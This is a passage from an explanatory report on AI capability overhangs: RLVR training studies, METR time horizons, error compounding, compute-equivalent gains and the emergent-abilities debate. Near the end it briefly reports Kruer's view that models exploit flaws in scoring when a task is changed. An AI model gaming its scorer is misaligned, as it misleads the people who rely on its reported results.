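Databricks reports much larger changes in its 2026 paper *KARL*, which describes agents that answer questions by searching large collections of documents. The company trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, to find a person or thing that fits several clues scattered across web pages. The researchers first had the model attempt each practice question 16 times, then trained it only on the questions it solved in some attempts but not all.

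After training, the model solved 37.2% of the questions it had never solved before at least once in 16 new attempts. Of the questions it had always solved, 6.4% became unreliable and none became unsolved. On a second task, writing reports from biomedical papers, the best of two attempts by a trained model scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the original model.

The researchers present this as direct evidence that training expands what a model can do, but 16 failures are weak evidence that the original model could not solve a question. A model with a 5% success rate fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. If training raised the success rate on each of these questions from 0.5% to just 3%, the trained model would solve about 39% of them at least once in 16 attempts, which could account for the whole result. Running the original model for another 16 attempts on each question would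 have shown how many of the "unsolved" questions it could solve without training.

However, the agents learned to search better. They looked at 37% more distinct documents on the web questions and made fewer unnecessary searches after finding what they needed. They also became better at summarising their own notes, which they had to do whenever the record of a search grew too long. When the original model did the searching and the trained one wrote its summaries, the score rose from 44% to 54%. On many of the questions it never solved, the original model used up most of its 200 steps. An agent that wastes fewer steps will finish more of these questions, much as DeepScaleR benefited from finishing its answers within the token limit.

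### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Sharpening might also depend on what happens before RLVR. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied RLVR to versions saved along the way. RLVR raised pass@1 on grade-school maths from about 2% to 18% for the version trained on only 4 billion of the planned 50 billion tokens, although some runs this early failed to improve at all.

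When RLVR came directly after pretraining, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then slipped during RLVR. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the practice problems, so RLVR could add little. They conclude that sharpening comes from the usual order of training, not from RLVR itself.

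That conclusion is too strong. The maths models that Yue and colleagues tested and Yang's GRPO models also went straight from pretraining to RLVR, and their base models still overtook the trained versions. Yang's base models moved ahead at around 200 attempts, so a test that stops at 32 would have missed it.

The experiment is more useful for understanding what makes RLVR work. Applying RLVR directly was less effective on harder competition problems. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after RLVR but barely changed how much RLVR improved them. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to pretraining made the improvement much larger. The versions with the highest pass@k before RLVR generally also did best after it.

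### Building new methods from familiar steps

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial task for which researchers know all of the model's training data. Abdulsalam and colleagues invented a set of rules for rewriting strings of letters. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", for example, a model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They pretrained a small transformer on chains of such single steps, then used RLVR to teach it to reduce long strings to one target letter. The model earned a reward for reaching the target in the right format, whether or not the steps in between were valid.

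Each answer could be at most 256 tokens long, and on the harder problems even the shortest series of single steps did not fit. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", or making two separate reductions at once. The pretraining data contained only single steps, so the model must have combined them into shortcuts during RLVR. It first became better at single steps, and the shortcuts became dominant much later.

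Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RLVR with fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. The fine-tuned model improved faster at first, then levelled off. It learned to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened not to matter, so it picked up many false shortcuts. RLVR also uses the failed attempts, and it makes a bad habit less likely when that habit is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

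How many shortcuts a model developed during reinforcement learning depended on its pretraining data. Models that had seen many reductions in a row developed shortcuts. A model that had seen the same proportion of reductions, but more often in isolation, developed far fewer.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. They then tested it on 40 circuits at each of four levels of difficulty beyond the token limit. RLVR enabled it to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at these levels within 16 attempts. Before RLVR, it had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Each solution found after RLVR used at least one valid shortcut. The model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut on seven of nine circuits, although nobody had demonstrated it and the training problems had never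 required it.

The token limit made these problems hard. The model could already carry out the individual steps, and with more tokens it might have solved many of the problems by a longer method. RLVR gave it a shorter method, which is a real gain, but different from becoming able to solve a kind of problem it had no way of solving before.

This also helps reconcile the experiments. Du and colleagues trained on problems that the model could already solve fairly often, and it mostly learned to do the same things more consistently. Abdulsalam and colleagues made the familiar method too long to succeed, and the model found another. They also included plenty of problems within the limit, which gave the model early successes to learn from, much as easier graphs did in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments. RLVR seems able both to make existing methods more reliable and to produce new ones, and the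 training problems help determine which happens.

### What repeated failure can't prove

All the experiments that count successes have a limit in common. A run of failures only rules out success rates above a certain level:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 4,096 | 0.07% |

The last column does not reach zero at any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. The claim that RLVR never goes beyond the base model is therefore almost impossible to refute if taken literally.

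Sampling settings can make an answer impossible to produce, but that is weak evidence about the model itself. Yue and colleagues and Yang both set top-p, a common sampling setting, to 0.95. At each step, this keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. A solution that depends on a discarded token will never appear, even if the model gives that token a 2% chance.

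Extrapolating from fewer attempts doesn't solve the problem either. Success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 will both usually produce no successes in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the first produces at least one success 98% of the time and the second only 4% of the time. Yang used results from 256 attempts to predict performance at 4,096. The best estimates put the fine-tuned model slightly behind its base model and one of the GRPO models ahead, but the actual results were the reverse in both cases.

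A claim that a task was impossible before training needs to include the number of attempts and the token limit. Failure in 16 attempts is much weaker evidence than failure in 4,096. To show that a method is new, researchers need to examine the steps as well as count the successes. Abdulsalam and colleagues could do this because they had generated all the pretraining data themselves.

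## Long tasks: how small failure rates add up

An agent can be able to do every step of a long job and still fail the job most of the time, because there are many steps and one mistake may spoil the result. METR measures how well agents handle long tasks by their time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The agent usually works several times faster than that.

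*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays experts to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

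### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success depends on length. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Success then falls by half with each additional horizon H:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes 50% of tasks that take a person 27 hours and 25% of those that take 54 hours. Its risk of failure is about 2.5% for each hour the task would take a person, so it would finish only 36% of 40-hour tasks.

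Turning the formula around gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is H × log₂(1/s):

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 32% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 1.4% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 2.3 minutes |

Halving the failure rate doubles H, which doubles every length in the last column. The agent could then do 54-hour tasks half the time and 47-minute tasks 99% of the time. On a task of fixed length, halving the failure rate changes the success rate to its square root, so 25% becomes 50% and 50% becomes 71%. To do 27-hour tasks 99% of the time, the agent would need a failure rate 69 times lower, which takes about six halvings.

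Ord fitted this curve by eye to METR's results for six agents and found that it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. He claimed only that something like a constant rate seemed roughly true on METR's tasks.

### Horizons at higher success rates

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter than the model predicts. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) relayed the figures for GPT-5, and *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) gives approximate figures for Claude Mythos from METR's charts.

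| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Mythos | about 17 hours | about 3 hours | 5.5 hours |

Ord considered the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. For the two later models, the measured 80% horizon is little more than half the prediction. If the same ratio held for a 27-hour horizon, the 80% horizon would be about five hours instead of 8.7.

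The difference grows at higher success rates. METR's curve has the form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls. With β at about 0.8, the value that fits GPT-5 or Mythos, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of five or six minutes, compared with 23 minutes under the constant-rate model. *Current Limitations of LLMs* puts Mythos at 99% on four-minute tasks. For Mythos, METR's curve gives about three minutes and the constant-rate model gives 15, so the reported figure is much closer to METR's curve. But that figure probably comes from the fitted curve itself, in which case it isn't a separate measurement.

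METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, no agent can score above 99%.

Even the 50% horizons are uncertain for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few long tasks have reliable human times. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon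 could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time of horizons was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Tasks that always fail and tasks that sometimes fail

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is inconsistent on every task or always fails the same ones. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

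GPT-5's six runs either all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of tasks. They would have agreed on only 3% of tasks if its success rate were 50% on every task, and on 29% if its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The pattern also appears beyond GPT-5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

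In the per-task data, an agent succeeds nearly always or nearly never on most tasks, but it is inconsistent on a sizeable group. That group is the clearest sign of an overhang and the natural place for reinforcement learning to start. It probably also includes some of the tasks GPT-5 "never" completed, because six failures in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%.

Differences between tasks can also explain why 80% horizons are so short. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The risk on each task is constant, but the average does not behave that way:

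| Task length | Average success | Constant rate, starting from the same one-hour figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 7% |

The hard tasks lower the average early on, then have little further effect because the agent already fails nearly all of them. The 50% horizon in this example is about 2.6 hours and the 80% horizon is about 38 minutes, a quarter as long. (Very hard problems have the same effect on pass@k, where they turn exponential curves into a power law.)

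### Whether the risk changes during a task

The slow decline in the last table could easily be mistaken for a sign that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Zhao describes a 2026 analysis in which Hamilton fitted a curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents' failure rates fall systematically during a task.

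Zhao proves that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. When β is below 1, a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce exactly the same curve whether the failure rate on each task falls, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because each task has only one length.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate is constant during a task. If it is, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs is p², which is also the chance of succeeding once on an otherwise similar task that is twice as long. This is true for any failure rate, so it also holds for a mix of tasks with different rates. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in both runs should therefore be half its ordinary horizon. For the leading models in METR's newer data, Zhao estimates that it is around 70% of the ordinary horizon. Taken at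 face value, this means that the failure rate rises during a task.

There are two reasons for caution. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results for all ten leading models were compatible with a constant rate. The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and METR's data can't be used to check this assumption.

Zhao tested the assumption on a task where a program can check every step. The model starts with a number and, at each step, multiplies the last result by one number and adds another, taking both from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B tried 100 such problems, eight times each in a 24-step version and eight times each in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model could do those 24 steps, but it failed on them more often in the longer task, getting them right in only 573 of 800 runs, compared with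 697 of 800 runs of the short version.

A follow-up experiment traced most of this to the longer lists of numbers, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that loss. The experiments covered only two small models and one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect in real software work is unknown. But longer software tasks tend to come with more files and longer instructions, which may be part of the reason success falls with length.

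### Carrying out a plan

Zhao's task requires no planning, since the prompt gives the model the whole procedure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also supplied the plan, in order to test execution separately from planning. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them at every turn which words to look up and add to a running total. Because the models had the plan and all the facts they needed, their mistakes were in execution.

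Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Short tests can hide this difference. If a task fails at the first mistake, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point.

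Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer. To look for another cause, the researchers wrote the earlier part of the conversation themselves and varied how many of the model's supposed answers were wrong. The more mistakes this history contained, the more likely the model was to get the next step wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that a language model is trained to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

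Letting the models reason before each answer largely removed self-conditioning, but making them larger did not. Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length, since both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering and still did worse on the longer version.

Self-conditioning can affect the score only on tasks where an agent can still correct a mistake. When one mistake fails the task, the task has already failed by the time self-conditioning starts.

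### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Many real tasks allow repairs. A programmer or agent that introduces a bug can run the tests, see the failure and fix it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of steps then end in failure, so the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69, a horizon ten times longer, while still making mistakes at the same rate.

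This is probably a large part of why horizons have grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the increase mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Ord took the good fit of the constant-rate model as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The shape of the curve is weak evidence for that, because an agent that repairs a fixed share of its mistakes also has a constant failure rate. Its rate is lower, so its curve has the same shape but a longer half-life.

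Ord's comparison with people is more suggestive. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. People may be better than models at recovering from mistakes. However, Ord notes that the human results combine people of different ability, which flattens the curve in the same way as a mixture of tasks.

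An agent can also check its finished work. *Current Limitations of LLMs* calculates that if a model makes a mistake 10% of the time, a second pass of equal accuracy would catch 90% of the mistakes and leave an error rate of about 1%, for twice the cost. The post notes that this doesn't always hold, because checking is sometimes much harder than doing. The calculation also assumes that the second pass is independent of the first. A model that fails a task on all six runs may well miss the same mistake when it checks its own work, especially if the earlier answer is still in its context.

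Dividing the job can help more, provided that something reliable checks the parts. In one of Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. Its failure rate in each block of six steps was only 1.4% to 4.6%, about the same as on the ordinary 24-step version. The improvement may have come from the shorter lists or from removing the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt. Either way, the fresh start required the correct value at step 24. A program could supply that value for arithmetic, but many longer jobs have no easy way to confirm intermediate results.

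## What the overhang implies for the pace of progress

Capability overhangs are the basis of an argument that AI could keep improving for years without a scientific breakthrough:

1. Current models succeed at many tasks on some attempts but not reliably.
2. If a model sometimes succeeds at a task, developers can usually make it succeed more often with targeted training data.
3. Developers can do this for one task after another.
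4. AI should therefore become steadily more useful, even if base models barely improve.

Repeated trials support the first step well. The second is often true, but a success rate above zero doesn't guarantee it, because reinforcement learning can also make a model give a wrong answer consistently. The third depends on cost, and the fourth depends on how much valuable work the fixable tasks account for.

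Andrew Ng describes progress in much this way in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He writes that improvement got harder once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, researchers now find or generate relevant data, clean it and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng calls this piecemeal and laborious, and notes that people can do a far wider range of tasks after reading far less. He still expects rapid progress, because small improvements add up and models generalise a little beyond what they have practised.

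### How much developers can add after pretraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after pretraining, including fine-tuning, prompting and tools. To compare results from different tests, they asked how much more computing power, or compute, pretraining would have needed to produce the same improvement:

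compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to pretrain the model. C′ is the amount that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score.

In one experiment, a small GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy fine-tuned to judge solutions picked the best. This beat the largest GPT-3 model, which was fine-tuned on correct solutions but did not use this selection step. Pretraining the largest model took about 26 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is over 26.

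| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 in maths | 0.05% |
| Training on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved | Over 22 in programming | 0.04% |
| Training the model to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% |
| Training on carefully cleaned technical papers | Over 67 in maths, about 5 in other technical subjects | 10% |
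| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. This is good evidence that models had a lot of room for cheap improvement in 2023.

The individual figures are rough because they come from other researchers' papers, which may feature the tests on which a technique did best. The measure also depends on how much extra pretraining helps. In one comparison, training a verifier on people's checks of every step, instead of only the final answer, raised the maths score by 8 points. Using 200 times as much pretraining compute raised it by 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times as much pretraining compute (200^(8/20)). If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the same gain would be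 equivalent to using about 69 times as much.

A model can also remain unreliable after a large compute-equivalent gain. In the coding-puzzle result, a problem counts as solved if any of 100 attempts works, even if the other 99 fail.

The compute figures don't include people's time. Training the verifier on individual steps took only about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps. At five seconds per step, that is over 1,100 hours of work.

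Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to find more techniques, so that a model like GPT-4 could become significantly more capable with only minor changes. But they thought some techniques, such as majority voting, might give one-time gains, and they suspected that combining several would bring diminishing returns. They also noted that larger models often benefit more. If they were right, progress would gradually slow without better base models. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so released models already include those gains.

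### Old and new models after the same fine-tuning

Some of the apparent progress in base models may come from targeted data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined this with 53 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean training on data that resembles a test, such as other multiple-choice questions, but doesn't include the test's own questions.

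They compared models from before and after November 2023, adjusting for pretraining compute. The newer models did much better. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, which consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for the general-knowledge test MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The newer models' lead vanished:

| Test | Newer models' lead | Difference after the same fine-tuning |
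|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 16.8 points | 0.1 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no real lead in the usual format, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer separately. The lead appeared only when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to choose, as MMLU does. Newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without having more knowledge.

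The researchers also created the lead on purpose by fine-tuning a random half of the older models. This put that half 9 points ahead on MMLU and 19 points ahead on GSM8K. They then removed the lead by fine-tuning both halves.

In these results, fine-tuning on task-relevant data took some older models from guessing to scores well above chance. But after models had the same fine-tuning, a formula based almost entirely on pretraining compute explained 96–99% of the variation in their scores. The extra data let each model reach the score that its compute allowed, and going further still took a larger pretraining run. The fine-tuning also used hundreds of thousands of examples, which is a lot for one kind of task.

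Many newer models are smaller and were trained on more text, so they are cheaper to run, an advantage the comparison does not show. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for instance, nearly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion.

### Predicting what further training can reach

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used the link with compute to predict how far later training can take a base model. They collected scores for about 5,000 models, tested over 2,000 more, and estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. Only about one model in 50 does better, so this is a practical estimate of what a skilled developer can achieve. They call it the capability boundary and describe it with an S-shaped curve:

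boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is pretraining compute, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1. The boundary therefore rises from y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. The researchers estimate y₀, L, a and b separately for each test.

On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a curve fitted to older models also held for models released over the next few months. The share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On hard maths problems, more new models than expected beat the curve, which means that developers were getting more out of the same compute.

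Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on maths and following instructions. This matches the fine-tuning experiments in which a few thousand examples could not supply missing facts. If base models stopped improving, maths performance would probably keep rising for some time, and general knowledge would probably level off much sooner.

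Predictions for maths can go out of date quickly. One of the researchers' curves puts the boundary at 54% for a model with 10^24 operations of pretraining compute. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about that much to train on 13 trillion tokens, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Yet the researchers estimate the boundary at 94% for the latest models of that size, up from 3% for the earliest. On MMLU-Pro, the boundary for these models rose less, from 15% to 52%. Longer pretraining probably accounts for some of both increases.

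The boundary reflects what developers have achieved so far, so a new training method could raise it. On maths, newer releases raised it mainly for models with the most pretraining compute. Better training methods therefore seem to help more when the base model is also better, which counts against the claim that progress would continue much as before without better base models.

### Why steady gains can look sudden

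These results are average scores on separate questions, but users often need a whole job to be right. Suppose a model fills in forms with 20 fields, and mistakes in different fields are independent. If its accuracy per field rises from 90% to 99%, the share of entirely correct forms rises from 12% (0.9^20) to 82% (0.99^20).

If the error rate per field halves every year, progress looks like this:

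| Year | Errors per field | Forms with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 88% |

Someone who counted only forms with no mistakes would see a useless model become a fairly good one in about three years, although the error rate per field fell at the same pace throughout. The same happens with long tasks. The effect is weaker when mistakes cluster. A model that gets every field wrong on 10% of forms and makes no other mistakes is 90% accurate per field, but it completes 90% of the forms correctly.

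When a model becomes useful also depends on whether anyone can check its work. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to fill in a form and two minutes to check one, and redoes any form that contains a mistake. With the model's help, a form takes 2 + 10 × (1 − p) minutes on average, where p is the share of forms the model gets right. That saves time once p is above 20%, which happens in year 2. A business that can't check the forms and can accept mistakes in only 1% of them would have to wait until about year 9. A steadily improving model can therefore become useful to different businesses many years apart.

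### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Small models do no better than guessing, but models beyond a certain size do much better. If abilities really appear this way, tests of current models may be little help in predicting what the next ones can do.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a different explanation, similar to the example of the forms. When GPT-3 models added long numbers, the share of perfect answers jumped with model size. But token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, improved smoothly. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

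Critics made several objections. The 2022 paper had already scored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and still found the jumps. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic skill at all. If the right answer is 1,000, then 1,001 and 9,000 are both one digit away from it. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance was only weakly related to perfect answers on a word-unscrambling task. Smooth progress in edit distance would therefore be a poor guide to when perfect answers will become more common.

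Measures based on probability can mislead too. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a similar comparison to show that the score can improve a lot even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

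Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found them on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they measured the probability of the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found one on MMLU with the Brier score. Researchers have also traced some sudden improvements in small models to changes in attention during pretraining, so the choice of measure can't explain every jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

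### Moving the jump with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability before it shows up in ordinary tests. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA models, saved at different points in pretraining, on varying amounts of data for a task. They described the results with this formula:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's average error in predicting text, which falls during pretraining. The score stays at B, close to guessing, until L drops below E, and then rises at a rate set by A. More fine-tuning data increases E, so improvement starts in less capable models. The researchers measured this shift at several amounts of data and extrapolated to the point at which a model would start to improve with only a few examples in its prompt. In some cases, they predicted this point correctly using models with a quarter of the pretraining compute needed to reach it.

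Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a larger shift. Without fine-tuning, MMLU scores started to rise at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they started to rise at 5.6 × 10^20, about 1/23 as much.

A score no better than guessing is weak evidence that a model is far from being able to do a task. A forecaster can test for an overhang directly by fine-tuning the model and seeing whether its score improves. This method needs suitable training data, though, and detecting a capability at a quarter of the compute needed for it to appear without fine-tuning doesn't give much warning when developers scale up quickly.

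### One research task over three years

In a small study, 12 models released over about three years, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an AI safety experiment from 2018. In the 2018 experiment, two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A correct reproduction had to meet 14 requirements.

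Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and all three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but someone who recorded only success or failure would have seen a sudden jump. By GPT-4.1 and o3, most of the code looked right but had subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the two programs cooperate instead of compete.

A second conclusion from the experiment is that some tasks may seem impossible to verify today because models are still too weak to produce anything worth grading. The earliest attempts were so bad that a checker would have had almost nothing to reward, so the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Later, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

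This is one task with three attempts per model, and newer models may have seen the published experiment or code for it in training. Reproducing the experiment also has a known right answer, unlike much research.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Rejection is also a pass-or-fail result, so it could hide steady improvement like that seen in the 2018 reproduction. To find out, someone would have to grade papers from several generations of models in more detail. Until then, the rejections are good evidence that agents can't yet do such research, but weak evidence about how soon they will.

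### The cost of fixing one task at a time

In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer accepts much of the incremental argument. He agrees that leading labs have a general recipe for teaching models almost any specific task with clearly defined levels of performance. But he thinks models generalise only to tasks very close to those they were trained on, and that small changes to a familiar task can make them fail or exploit flaws in the scoring.

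Kruer argues that only rigorous specifications can prevent this exploitation, and that few people know both a subject and how to write such specifications for it. He estimates that chip projects typically have about three engineers specifying and checking the design for every engineer creating it. Human review is the best alternative, but people can't keep up with how much models produce. On this view, AI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was an unusually easy case, because mathematicians had spent decades examining the problem statement and a program could check the proof.

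Kruer's essay reports no experiments, and the evidence on generalisation is more mixed than he suggests. Training on easy questions has often helped with hard ones, but agents have failed to apply rules that their examples left out. His point about cost is stronger. Suppose it costs $50,000 to specify a task, produce training data for it and test the result, and each use of the improved model saves $2. The work pays for itself after 25,000 uses. Developers would sensibly start with the most common tasks, and many rare ones would never be worth the cost. Even if every fix worked, progress would slow as the remaining tasks got rarer.

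Rare problems also appear within common tasks. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out predictions shared by people who disagree about AI's long-term future. They expected existing benchmarks to be largely solved by 2028, but they also expected rare errors to keep AI unsuitable for work that needs very high reliability through at least 2029.

Lower costs for developers wouldn't remove every delay, because adoption can lag behind reliability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test drugs.

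### If AI makes its own training data

Most of the $50,000 in the example pays for people's time. If AI could do the same work for $500, the training would pay for itself after 250 uses, and far more tasks would be worth training for. The incremental process could then become much faster without working any differently.

AI can already do part of this work. The CRAFT system found a model's weaknesses in finance and law and generated examples to address them, though its gains were modest. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes several systems that improve themselves by proposing a change, trying it, checking the result and keeping what works. Some write their own practice problems. According to the article, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern and aims for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

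The article also identifies verification as the main limit. Progress came first in maths and programming because answers there are easy to score. The answers got worse over time in R-Zero, a system that produces its own questions and answers.

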